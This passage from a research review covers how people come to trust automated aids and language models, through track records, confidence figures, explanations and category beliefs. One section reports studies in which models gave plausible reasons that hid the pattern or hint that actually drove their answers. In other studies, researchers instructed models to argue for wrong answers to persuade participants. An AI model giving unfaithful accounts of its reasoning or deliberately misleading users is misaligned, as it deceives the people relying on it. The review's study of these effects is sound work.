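T(t) is trust on trial t, P is how efficiently the plant ran, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random variation. A₁ and A₂ measure how strongly performance and faults affect trust, and the φ terms set how much the previous trial affects current trust. φ₁ sets how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ is 0.6 and a fault lowers trust by 3 points, then, ignoring the other terms, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 points of that loss remain on the next three trials.

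Unlike the ideal learner described above, a person like this forgets. Forgetting would be a mistake with an aid that never changes, but it is sensible in a plant where faults come and go. Its drawback is that trust never settles completely, however long the record grows.

According to Lee and See, trust recovers after a temporary fault, but after a permanent one it keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability, which a simple count of errors doesn't measure, can matter more than its size. In two experiments that Lee and See cite, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can correct for a pump that always runs 10% too fast, and a doctor can allow for an aid that always misses disease on both sides.

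The order of successes and failures also affects trust. In research on imperfect traffic information, trust was more resilient when the system started out reliable and got worse than when it started out unreliable and improved. An ideal learner who assumed constant accuracy would reach the same estimate from the same results in any order. Inertia alone would not give early failures a lasting effect, because their influence would fade as new results came in. The feedback loop between trust and use may explain a lasting effect, because people who stop using a system don't see it improve.

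Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues criticise the time-series model for not explaining why trust should be a simple weighted sum, and for applying only where researchers can define "performance" and "fault" as they did in the plant. The model also treats improvements and declines in performance as having equal and opposite effects on trust, apart from its separate term for faults. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance while each equation remains easy to interpret.

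### Trust set against self-confidence

The doctor's decision to use the aid also depends on how good she thinks she is without it. John Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with the pasteurisation plant. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias explained most of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. Trust alone did not account for their choices between manual and automatic control. Lee replicated this in a further experiment with different faults and found that the individual biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation.

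Ji Gao and John Lee later put the comparison into an equation. In their model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present it, trust T and self-confidence SC each move a fraction s of the way towards the person's latest belief about how capable the automation is, or how capable they are themselves:

T(n) = (1 − s)·T(n−1) + s·(belief about the automation) + random variation

SC(n) = (1 − s)·SC(n−1) + s·(belief about oneself) + random variation

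A person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their self-confidence (T − SC). If the doctor's trust in the aid is 84 and her confidence in her own reading is 80, she slightly prefers the aid. An error that lowers her trust to 79 makes her slightly prefer her own reading. But if she has just missed two fractures and her self-confidence has fallen to 70, she still prefers the aid after the same error. This may be why the same failure leads some people to abandon an aid and others to keep it. In a study of a car navigation aid that Lee and See describe, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way.

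Self-confidence can also be badly calibrated. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did, because the researchers had based it on the participants' behaviour. An accurate count of the aid's successes would not have corrected that mistake.

### Learning what an aid's confidence means

Many aids give a confidence level with each output. An X-ray aid might label one film abnormal with 95% confidence and the next with 60%. If these figures were accurate, a doctor could use them to decide how much to trust the aid on each film, rather than relying on its average accuracy. But modern classifiers and language models often give figures that are too high, so she has to learn from experience how often the aid is right at each confidence level.

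Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can do this. In each of 50 trials, the 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether it was. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder did not help and the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half of the time, so calling it right on every trial would score only 50%.

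Each participant saw one of four versions of the AI. The standard version was usually right when its confidence was above 50% and usually wrong when it was below. The overconfident version reported higher confidence throughout, so the best dividing line was 75%. The underconfident version reported lower confidence throughout, so the best dividing line was 25%. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

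| Version | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for over- and underconfidence as well as they learned to use the standard version. However, the signal was unusually clear, since someone who knew exactly how the figures worked could have judged 97% of answers correctly.

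Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in two parts. One part turns the AI's reported confidence c into the accuracy v that the person expects:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w·log(c/(1 − c))

Both sides of the equation use log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, and figures near 0% or 100% are spread further apart. Baseline trust, b, is how much the person believes the AI when it reports 50%. Sensitivity to confidence, w, is how strongly their trust responds to the figure the AI reports. If w is 1 and b is 0, the person believes every figure as reported. If w is 0, they ignore the figures, and if w is negative, they trust the AI less when it reports higher confidence.

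The other part is a learning rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner developed for conditioning, in which people learn in proportion to their surprise. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The surprise is g − v, and the updates are

new b = b + λb·(g − v)

new w = w + λw·(g − v)·log(c/(1 − c))

where λb and λw are learning rates. They can take different values after right and wrong answers.

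On average, participants began with b at about 0.60 and w at about 0.69. Suppose the AI reports 90% confidence, which is 2.20 in log-odds. The person then expects it to be right with log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89% of the time. If the AI is wrong, the surprise is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, b falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.44, and w falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.34. The next time the AI reports 90%, the person expects it to be right about 76% of the time.

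If the AI had been right, the person's expected accuracy would have risen by only one percentage point, to about 90%. The error also raises the accuracy they expect when the AI reports 10% confidence, from about 29% to 43%, although they have seen nothing new about low-confidence answers. This is because w has fallen, so the accuracy they expect now depends less on the confidence the AI reports.

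The model correctly predicted 75% of individual judgements. By its estimates, people who saw the overconfident version lowered their baseline trust from 0.62 to −1.9, and those who saw the underconfident version raised it from 0.57 to 2.5. With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was higher after wrong answers (0.46 against 0.29), but with the underconfident AI it was much higher after right ones (0.51 against 0.14). A fixed tendency to give failures more weight would not easily explain this pattern. People seem to learn most from whichever results best show how the AI's confidence figures are wrong.

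The reversed version was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of answers correctly over the last 20 trials. With the reversed AI, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% with each of the others. Learners ended with a negative w of −2.15, while non-learners ended at 0.01. The non-learners had therefore stopped using the confidence figures altogether, rather than continuing to trust high confidence. That is a reasonable response to figures that seem useless, but these were highly informative.

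Few real aids have reversed confidence, so the results for overconfident and underconfident aids matter more in practice. Those results are encouraging, but participants learned the correct answer within moments of every judgement. A doctor might wait weeks for a biopsy result, and for many X-rays she would never learn whether her judgement was correct.

### Learning with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues examined what happens when people do not find out whether the advice they received was right. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor". In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

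The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer every time, an unhelpful one for the wrong answer every time, and a mixed one for the right answer half the time. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in that conversation.

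| Experiment and advisor | Feedback after each conversation | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
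| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiments 1 and 2 had 123 and 128 student participants, and each ended with a question that the participant had been unsure about. When participants received feedback, the advisor's record made a large difference to how persuasive its advice was. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

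Jones and colleagues ran those two experiments at different times, so differences between the groups of students might have explained the result. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also set a harder test, in which the advisor always argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the participant had already answered correctly with about 95% confidence. With feedback, 67% of participants gave in to the helpful advisor and 21% to the unhelpful one. Without feedback, 38% gave in to the helpful advisor and 48% to the unhelpful one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

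Some participants received only a one-line message naming an answer instead of a conversation. They switched much less often, but the record affected them similarly. Participants may simply have learned whether the source's answer was a good clue, without developing rapport through conversation.

Following the unhelpful advisor, as 61% of participants did in Experiment 1, can be reasonable by the standard of an ideal learner. Someone who starts with Beta(8, 2) and sees four failures reaches Beta(8, 6), a mean of 57%, so following the advisor still makes sense on a two-choice question they are unsure about. But participants didn't recognize that the advisor was wrong on purpose, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely. Had they realized that it always argued for the wrong answer, they could have answered correctly by choosing the other option.

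Giving in to the helpful advisor in Experiment 3 also looks worse than it was. The earlier conversations had covered two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. Participants therefore learned from feedback that the advisor had been right every time and that they had been right only half the time. In Gao and Lee's model, people compare their trust in an aid with their self-confidence, so both results favour the advisor.

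Participants who received no feedback could still detect some errors. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, if the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Yet people who had resisted the unhelpful advisor's false claims did not become more sceptical of its next claim. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

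Experiment 4 recruited adults online, gave all of them feedback and compared a language model with human advisors, who were other participants. A helpful record made the model much more persuasive than a mixed record did, but made no significant difference to how persuasive human advisors were. One possible reason is that human advisors often explained right answers badly. When arguing for a true claim, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model.

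Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and then lose it rather than gain more. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed, the model persuaded 83% of people and human advisors persuaded 50%. After a helpful record, the model's rate rose only to 90%, which was not a significant increase. The comparison between first and final conversations was not quite fair, because most of the first ones involved true claims, while half of the final ones involved false claims. A later analysis that balanced true and false claims found a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record can apparently add to trust, but trust has little room to rise.

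These experiments offered no payment for right answers and included only five short conversations, and the model argued for wrong answers because it was instructed to, not because it made ordinary mistakes. People might keep better track of an assistant's reliability if they had used it for months on questions that mattered to them, though they would still need some way to find out when it was wrong.

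### What people can learn when outcomes are hidden

People who get no feedback can instead judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people learned to tell good human advisors from bad ones without being told the answers, and in one of them people relied on whether the advisor agreed with them. This can work if they know something about the subject. The X-ray doctor is right on 80% of films, and she and the aid agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 74% of adult films (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), where the aid is 90% accurate, but on only 56% of children's films, where it is 60% accurate. She could notice this difference without seeing any test results.

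But if she were only guessing, she would agree with the aid on half of the films no matter how accurate it was. Jones and colleagues deliberately put their participants in this position. In the first four conversations, participants were right on half of the questions, and every advisor agreed with them on half. Agreement can also mislead an expert. If the same films are hard for both her and the aid, they will often make the same mistake, and she will take their agreement as confirmation.

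Partial feedback causes a different problem. Suppose the hospital orders further tests only when the aid labels a film abnormal. The doctor will hear about its false alarms, but she will learn of a missed pneumonia only if the patient comes back. Even if she updates perfectly on every result she sees, she could conclude that the aid is too cautious because she never learns of its most dangerous errors.

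## How people judge the way an aid works

The other half of the analytic process is judging the aid's logic. A doctor who seldom learns whether the X-ray aid was right can still ask whether its method suits the film in front of her. A track record gives her one accuracy figure for a whole group of films, but knowing how the aid works lets her trust its labels more on some of those films than on others.

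### From a mental model to trust in one case

To judge an aid's logic, a person needs a mental model, an idea of what the aid considers, what it ignores and where it is therefore likely to fail. The doctor knows that the X-ray aid compares one lung with the other, so she expects it to miss disease that affects both. She checks for haze on both sides of the film and trusts the aid's label less if both have it.

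Suppose 100 of the hospital's 900 adult films show a similar haze in both lungs, and the aid is right on only 50 of them. Since it is right on 90% of adult films overall, it must be right on 760 of the other 800. A doctor who knows only the overall figure follows the aid on every adult film and makes 90 errors. A doctor who also understands the comparison reads the hazy films herself, with her usual 80% accuracy, and follows the aid on the rest. The total falls to 60 errors, 20 of hers and 40 of the aid's.

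A wrong mental model can do harm. If the doctor wrongly believes that pacemakers make the aid less accurate, she will overrule it on films where it is right 90% of the time and make twice as many errors on them. Even a correct model doesn't help if she can't recognise the cases where the aid tends to fail, for example because the haze is too faint to see. The method in this example is also unusually simple. A modern image classifier combines many features of the image, so any one-sentence description of its method is at best roughly true.

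### What people assume about machines

People have ideas about how machines decide before they are told how a particular aid works. English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked people to predict how a human judge and an "autonomous computer" would decide the same legal case. In most versions, a bus had killed a woman's dog, and the evidence against the Blue Bus Company was either witness testimony or a base rate, the fact that the company ran most of the buses in the area.

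People usually find testimony more convincing than a base rate, even when both make guilt equally likely. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Gary Wells, 67% of participants would have found a company liable based on testimony, but only 8% would have done so based on a base rate. English and colleagues expected people to think that a computer would treat the two alike, because it would give an 80% probability the same weight whatever its source.

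Their first four experiments did not support this idea, but the fifth did. One difference was that only the earlier participants had seen cartoon pictures of the judges, so the sixth experiment showed the cartoons to some participants and gave others only text. Participants who read only text rated the human judge 0.72 points more likely, on a seven-point scale, to punish the company on testimony than on a base rate. For the computer, the difference was 0.05 points. Among participants who saw cartoons, the difference was 0.76 points for the human and 0.47 for the computer. English and colleagues suspect that the cartoons made the computer seem like a character in a story. If so, this part of people's mental model changes rather easily.

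In all six experiments, which had 2,664 participants in total, people expected the computer to be more ready than the human judge to act on whatever evidence it had. In the fifth experiment, they expected this for both rewards and punishments, but the gap was larger for punishments (0.88 points, compared with 0.50 for rewards). English and colleagues suggest that people think computers cannot feel doubt. A doctor with this belief might dismiss an X-ray aid's "abnormal" label as hasty, although the aid's makers choose how much evidence it needs and could set a stricter threshold than any radiologist's. The experiments measured predictions, not trust, so any effect on trust is a guess. People also tend to assume that the cases that are hard for humans are hard for machines.

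### Learning in advance why an aid fails

An aid's makers can replace such assumptions by telling people when and why the aid fails. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported further experiments in which a device helped people spot a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. Participants who saw the device make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The device looked for human shapes, and a tree's shadow can have one. Participants who knew this trusted and relied on the device more, whether or not that trust was warranted.

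The reason probably had this effect because it made the errors seem excusable without helping anyone predict them. Shadows are common in photographs of terrain, so participants still couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Similarly, the doctor learns little she can use if the X-ray aid's makers say that it sometimes mistakes harmless shadows for disease, but she knows what to look for if they say that it misses disease affecting both lungs.

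Advance information also protected trust in a driving-simulator experiment in Germany, where 47 people rode in a highly automated car. Some learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop safely at the roadside. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, among those whose car later malfunctioned.

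| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After the next successful overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told the cause (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Told the cause (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

The warning did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive. It seems to have prevented a brief dip in trust, but by the end the two groups' ratings were almost the same (5.96 and 5.90). The groups were small, and the practice stop may have had more effect than the explanation. The dip was not necessarily a mistake, since the malfunction gave new information to people who had not expected one.

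Information about an aid does not always change what people do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialist field. Giving people information about the system brought their confidence in it closer to its reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

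### Explanations of single answers

Many designers have tried to explain each output, for example by highlighting the part of an X-ray that most influenced the label. Experiments published around 2021 offered little support for this approach. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked a total of 3,800 participants, across several experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. All participants saw equivalent predictions, but the model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and only some participants saw its formula.

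Participants who saw the formula with two features predicted the model's output better, so they had formed a better mental model, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. Participants who saw a formula were also worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, for example about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

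In the same year, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI's help made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

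Unlike earlier aids, language models usually give fluent reasons for their answers, even when nobody asks for them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard two-choice questions, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. Participants did not find out whether their own answers were right. The last column of the table averages their accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong.

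| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases. They had asked ChatGPT to argue for each answer, and participants rated the quality of its arguments at 5.52 on a seven-point scale when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

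Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, make the share about half. Participants still agreed with answers that had contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for answers with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

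In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who mostly could not work out the answer themselves. High school graduates judged a language model's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. One group saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before its final answer, and another saw a summary of the trace. Another group saw an argument for the answer that a different model had written afterwards, and another saw arguments both for and against the answer. Each group had 25 people.

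| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. Compared with no explanation, reasoning traces increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so they did help, unless the difference is due to chance. False trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation (47%) and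 between 41% and 44% in the other groups. Two-sided arguments had the lowest false trust, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a 7-point difference in accepting them could easily be due to chance. Even the best groups judged only 60% of answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Together with the contradictions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, this suggests that poor reasoning indicates a wrong answer more reliably than good reasoning indicates a right one.

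### Whether an explanation lets people check the answer

In 2024, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations often disappoint because they are useful only as far as they let a person verify the aid's answer. If an aid solves a maze and draws its route, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall without knowing how the aid found the route. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows a doctor where the aid found signs of disease, but she must still decide whether the patch is a tumour. Fok and Weld added that most decisions are hard to verify with any kind of explanation.

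This theory explains much of the history. People could see from the apartment formula how the model worked, but they couldn't learn from it what an apartment was really worth. Similarly, a reader can't easily verify a plausible argument for one answer on a law school test without comparing it with the other options.

Checking also takes effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They proposed that people compare the benefits and drawbacks of checking an answer with those of accepting it. Explanations reduced overreliance when they were easy to use and when the maze was hard enough for them to save work. Larger rewards for correct answers also did so.

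The same comparison applies to the doctor. The aid is wrong on one adult film in ten. Suppose that checking a label for two minutes would catch 80% of these errors. On average, she would have to check 12.5 labels, or spend 25 minutes, to catch one error. If an explanation cut each check to 30 seconds, she would spend about six minutes per error caught. A busy doctor might reasonably accept labels without checking when each check takes two minutes, but check them when it takes 30 seconds.

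Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, designed explanations for users to check. A language model divided its reasoning about a mathematical word problem into self-contained steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. Users could click on a step to see which earlier steps it depended on, and could correct a step without discarding the ones before it. In an online experiment, 37 people used this version and 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Each person judged four answers, two of which were wrong.

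| Measure | Checkable steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Perceived ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Answers judged correctly | 62% | 68% |

People found the checkable steps significantly more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging the answers. Of the 37 people with checkable steps, 13 spotted a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning, although the difference could be chance in such small groups. Schröppel suggests that length may have offset the benefits, because the checkable explanations were about three times as long. This fits the idea that effort matters, since each step was easier to check but people had much more to read.

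Links to sources let people check an answer against something outside the model. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when answers came without an explanation, adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, 24% if they had sources but did not click, and 20% if they had no sources. Checking probably helped, though people who click may be more careful anyway.

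Asking the same model for more reasons is a weaker check. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. In a second round, participants could ask it for sources or a different explanation, or challenge its earlier responses. They changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

Some evidence suggests that Fok and Weld's argument is too strict. When participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment reported that they could not solve a problem, they judged 59% of answers correctly with a reasoning trace and 47% without an explanation. They presumably could not verify the answer, but may still have noticed signs of an error, such as a step that made no sense. When participants already knew the answer, they judged 80% correctly without an explanation. These subgroups are small, so the figures are imprecise. An explanation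 may also work better alongside other information. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool that links a language model's claims to evidence in research papers, cites earlier work in which explanations improved calibration mainly when people also saw suitable information about the AI's confidence.

An explanation doesn't help people who ignore it, so some designers require users to commit to their own answer before they see the aid's.

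### Whether stated reasons reflect what the model did

A language model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions arranged so that the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on a new question, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When the models' answers showed that they had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Palod and colleagues point out that the leading developers seem to show users summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original text, which can add inaccuracies.

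How much this matters depends on what the person uses the reasons for. Kim and colleagues treat an explanation as an account of why the answer is right, not of why the model gave it. Someone who can check that account does not need to know whether it also describes what happened inside the model. For example, a proof is valid if each of its steps is valid, however the model found it.

However, if the person uses the reasons to build a mental model of the aid, the reasons must describe how it actually works. Suppose the X-ray aid has learned to rely on a mark that the emergency department's machine prints on its films, because patients there are more often ill, but its explanations mention only haze in the lungs. The doctor would wrongly expect the aid to work equally well on films from another machine. Checking individual films for haze would not reveal the problem, since many of the emergency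 patients do have it.

Users cannot easily tell the two kinds of account apart. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Manasi Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations one at a time rated answers as equally trustworthy whether or not the explanation was faithful. In Palod and colleagues' own experiment, participants found arguments written afterwards by a different model most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They rated these arguments helpful 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the reasoning traces that the answering model had generated.

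### Analogies offered as explanations

Designers sometimes explain an aid with an analogy. Unlike the analogical process, these explanations are meant to help people analyse the aid. Gaole He, Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues have tested them in several experiments.

In a study published in 2023, people predicted whether applicants would repay loans, with advice from an AI system. Some saw only a figure for the system's accuracy, while others also saw an analogy explaining it through a more familiar situation. The analogies did not help people follow the system when it was right and rely on themselves when it was wrong, in either the original experiment with 281 participants or a follow-up with 248. The researchers concluded that familiar analogies can make an accuracy figure easier to understand, but that people may still rely too little on the system because they overestimate their own ability.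 Like the doctor in Gao and Lee's model, they compare the aid with themselves, and an analogy about the aid corrects only their judgment of the aid.

In a later experiment, the same group gave 280 people without medical training an imperfect AI system for detecting skin cancer. Its explanations referred to medical features that most participants did not understand, so the researchers added comparisons with everyday things. Again, the analogies did not improve reliance. Participants relied on the system somewhat more appropriately when they saw the part of the analogy about skin without the everyday comparison. Participants' comments suggested that they had been judging how plausible the analogy sounded instead of evaluating the system.

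### How well people judge their own understanding

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it may lead people to judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm made a decision. Half of the participants first had to explain the process in detail.

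| Decision | Human, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, no explanation first | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a scan shows disease | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who had not tried to explain the process thought they understood a radiologist much better than an algorithm reading the same scan. Among those who had tried, the gap shrank from 1.5 points to 0.3. The gap remained larger for recruiters, at 0.8 points, so perhaps people know a little more about how recruiters decide.

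Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. In one experiment, people's ratings of how well they understood their own way of assessing a defendant correlated more strongly with their ratings of how well they understood a judge's (0.76) than an algorithm's (0.48). In another, some participants first described how they differed from the radiologist or the algorithm. This weakened the illusion of understanding the radiologist but not the milder illusion of understanding the algorithm. An experiment on recruiting linked the illusion to greater trust in human decisions. A patient might therefore object to an X-ray aid's label because nobody can explain it, yet accept a radiologist's unexplained reading.

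Tully, Longoni and Appel, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, report seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not at all to submitting its work unchanged. For every ten more questions a student got right, the rating was about half a point lower on average. Experts and the public did not expect this. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose those who knew more about AI.

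In a study of 1,000 people, participants who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more, but they were also more likely to find it magical and to feel awe. Tully and colleagues propose that the sense of magic comes from seeing AI do things that seem to require human qualities, such as a sense of humour, and that it fades once people know how AI does them. People who knew less were keener to use AI, except for tasks that did not seem to need such qualities, where people who knew more were keener.

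These are correlations, and willingness to use AI is not the same as trust in it. The results also concern knowledge of AI in general, which may not include knowing where a particular aid fails. A doctor's score on the undergraduates' test may not show whether the doctor has learned, for example from the manual, that the X-ray aid misses disease on both sides.

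## How people judge an aid by its category and reputation

People usually form expectations of an aid before they have seen it work. In the analogical process, they place the aid in a category and expect from it what they expect from the category. For example, a doctor might use a regulator's approval, the maker's name or a friend's praise to classify a new X-ray aid as an "approved medical device" or an "AI product". *Whose Wisdom?* (2025), which compares the labels "machine learning" and "wisdom of the crowd", describes these first impressions as snap judgments that guide later reliance.

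The number of imaginary films with which an ideal learner starts, α + β, provides a measure of how much a category is worth. Suppose the aids in a category are right on a fraction m of films on average, and their accuracies have a standard deviation of s (roughly, how far a typical aid is from the average). The beta distribution that matches this has

α + β = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

If approved X-ray aids are right on 88% of adult films on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, then knowing that an aid is approved should count as much as seeing it read about 116 films. If products sold as "AI" have the same average but a standard deviation of 15 points, the label "AI" should count as much as seeing fewer than four. If a new aid then gets only 6 of its first 10 films right, a doctor who started from the approval should still expect about 86% accuracy, while one who started from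 the label should expect about 68%.

Hardly anyone knows these averages and standard deviations. People rely on what they believe about a category, and they may hold a belief about a loose category such as "machines" far more firmly than the evidence warrants.

### Beliefs about machines in general

*The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments comparing automated and human aids for a visual detection task, with nearly 275 students. In questionnaires, the students favoured the automated aids, but in the task they were more likely to underuse an automated aid than a human one. To explain this, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a "perfect automation schema", an expectation that machines work almost perfectly. On this account, people favour a machine before using it but are shocked when it errs, whereas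 they expect other people to make mistakes.

Later research suggests that the perfect automation schema combines two separate beliefs. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire to measure high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. In two studies, participants completed the questionnaire and then worked with imperfect aids. The two beliefs were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger loss of trust after the aids made errors.

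Two people can expect the same accuracy from an aid and still react very differently to its first error. Suppose two doctors both expect an X-ray aid to be right on about 97% of films. The first doctor's belief about its accuracy is Beta(28, 1). The second is 95% sure that the aid works, which to her means 99% accuracy, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is broken and no better than a coin toss. After the aid makes one mistake, the first doctor's estimate falls to 93%. For the second, an error is 50 times as likely from a broken aid as from a working one, so she now thinks it is probably broken, and her estimate falls to about 63%. She stops using the aid after that one error, although both doctors updated correctly.

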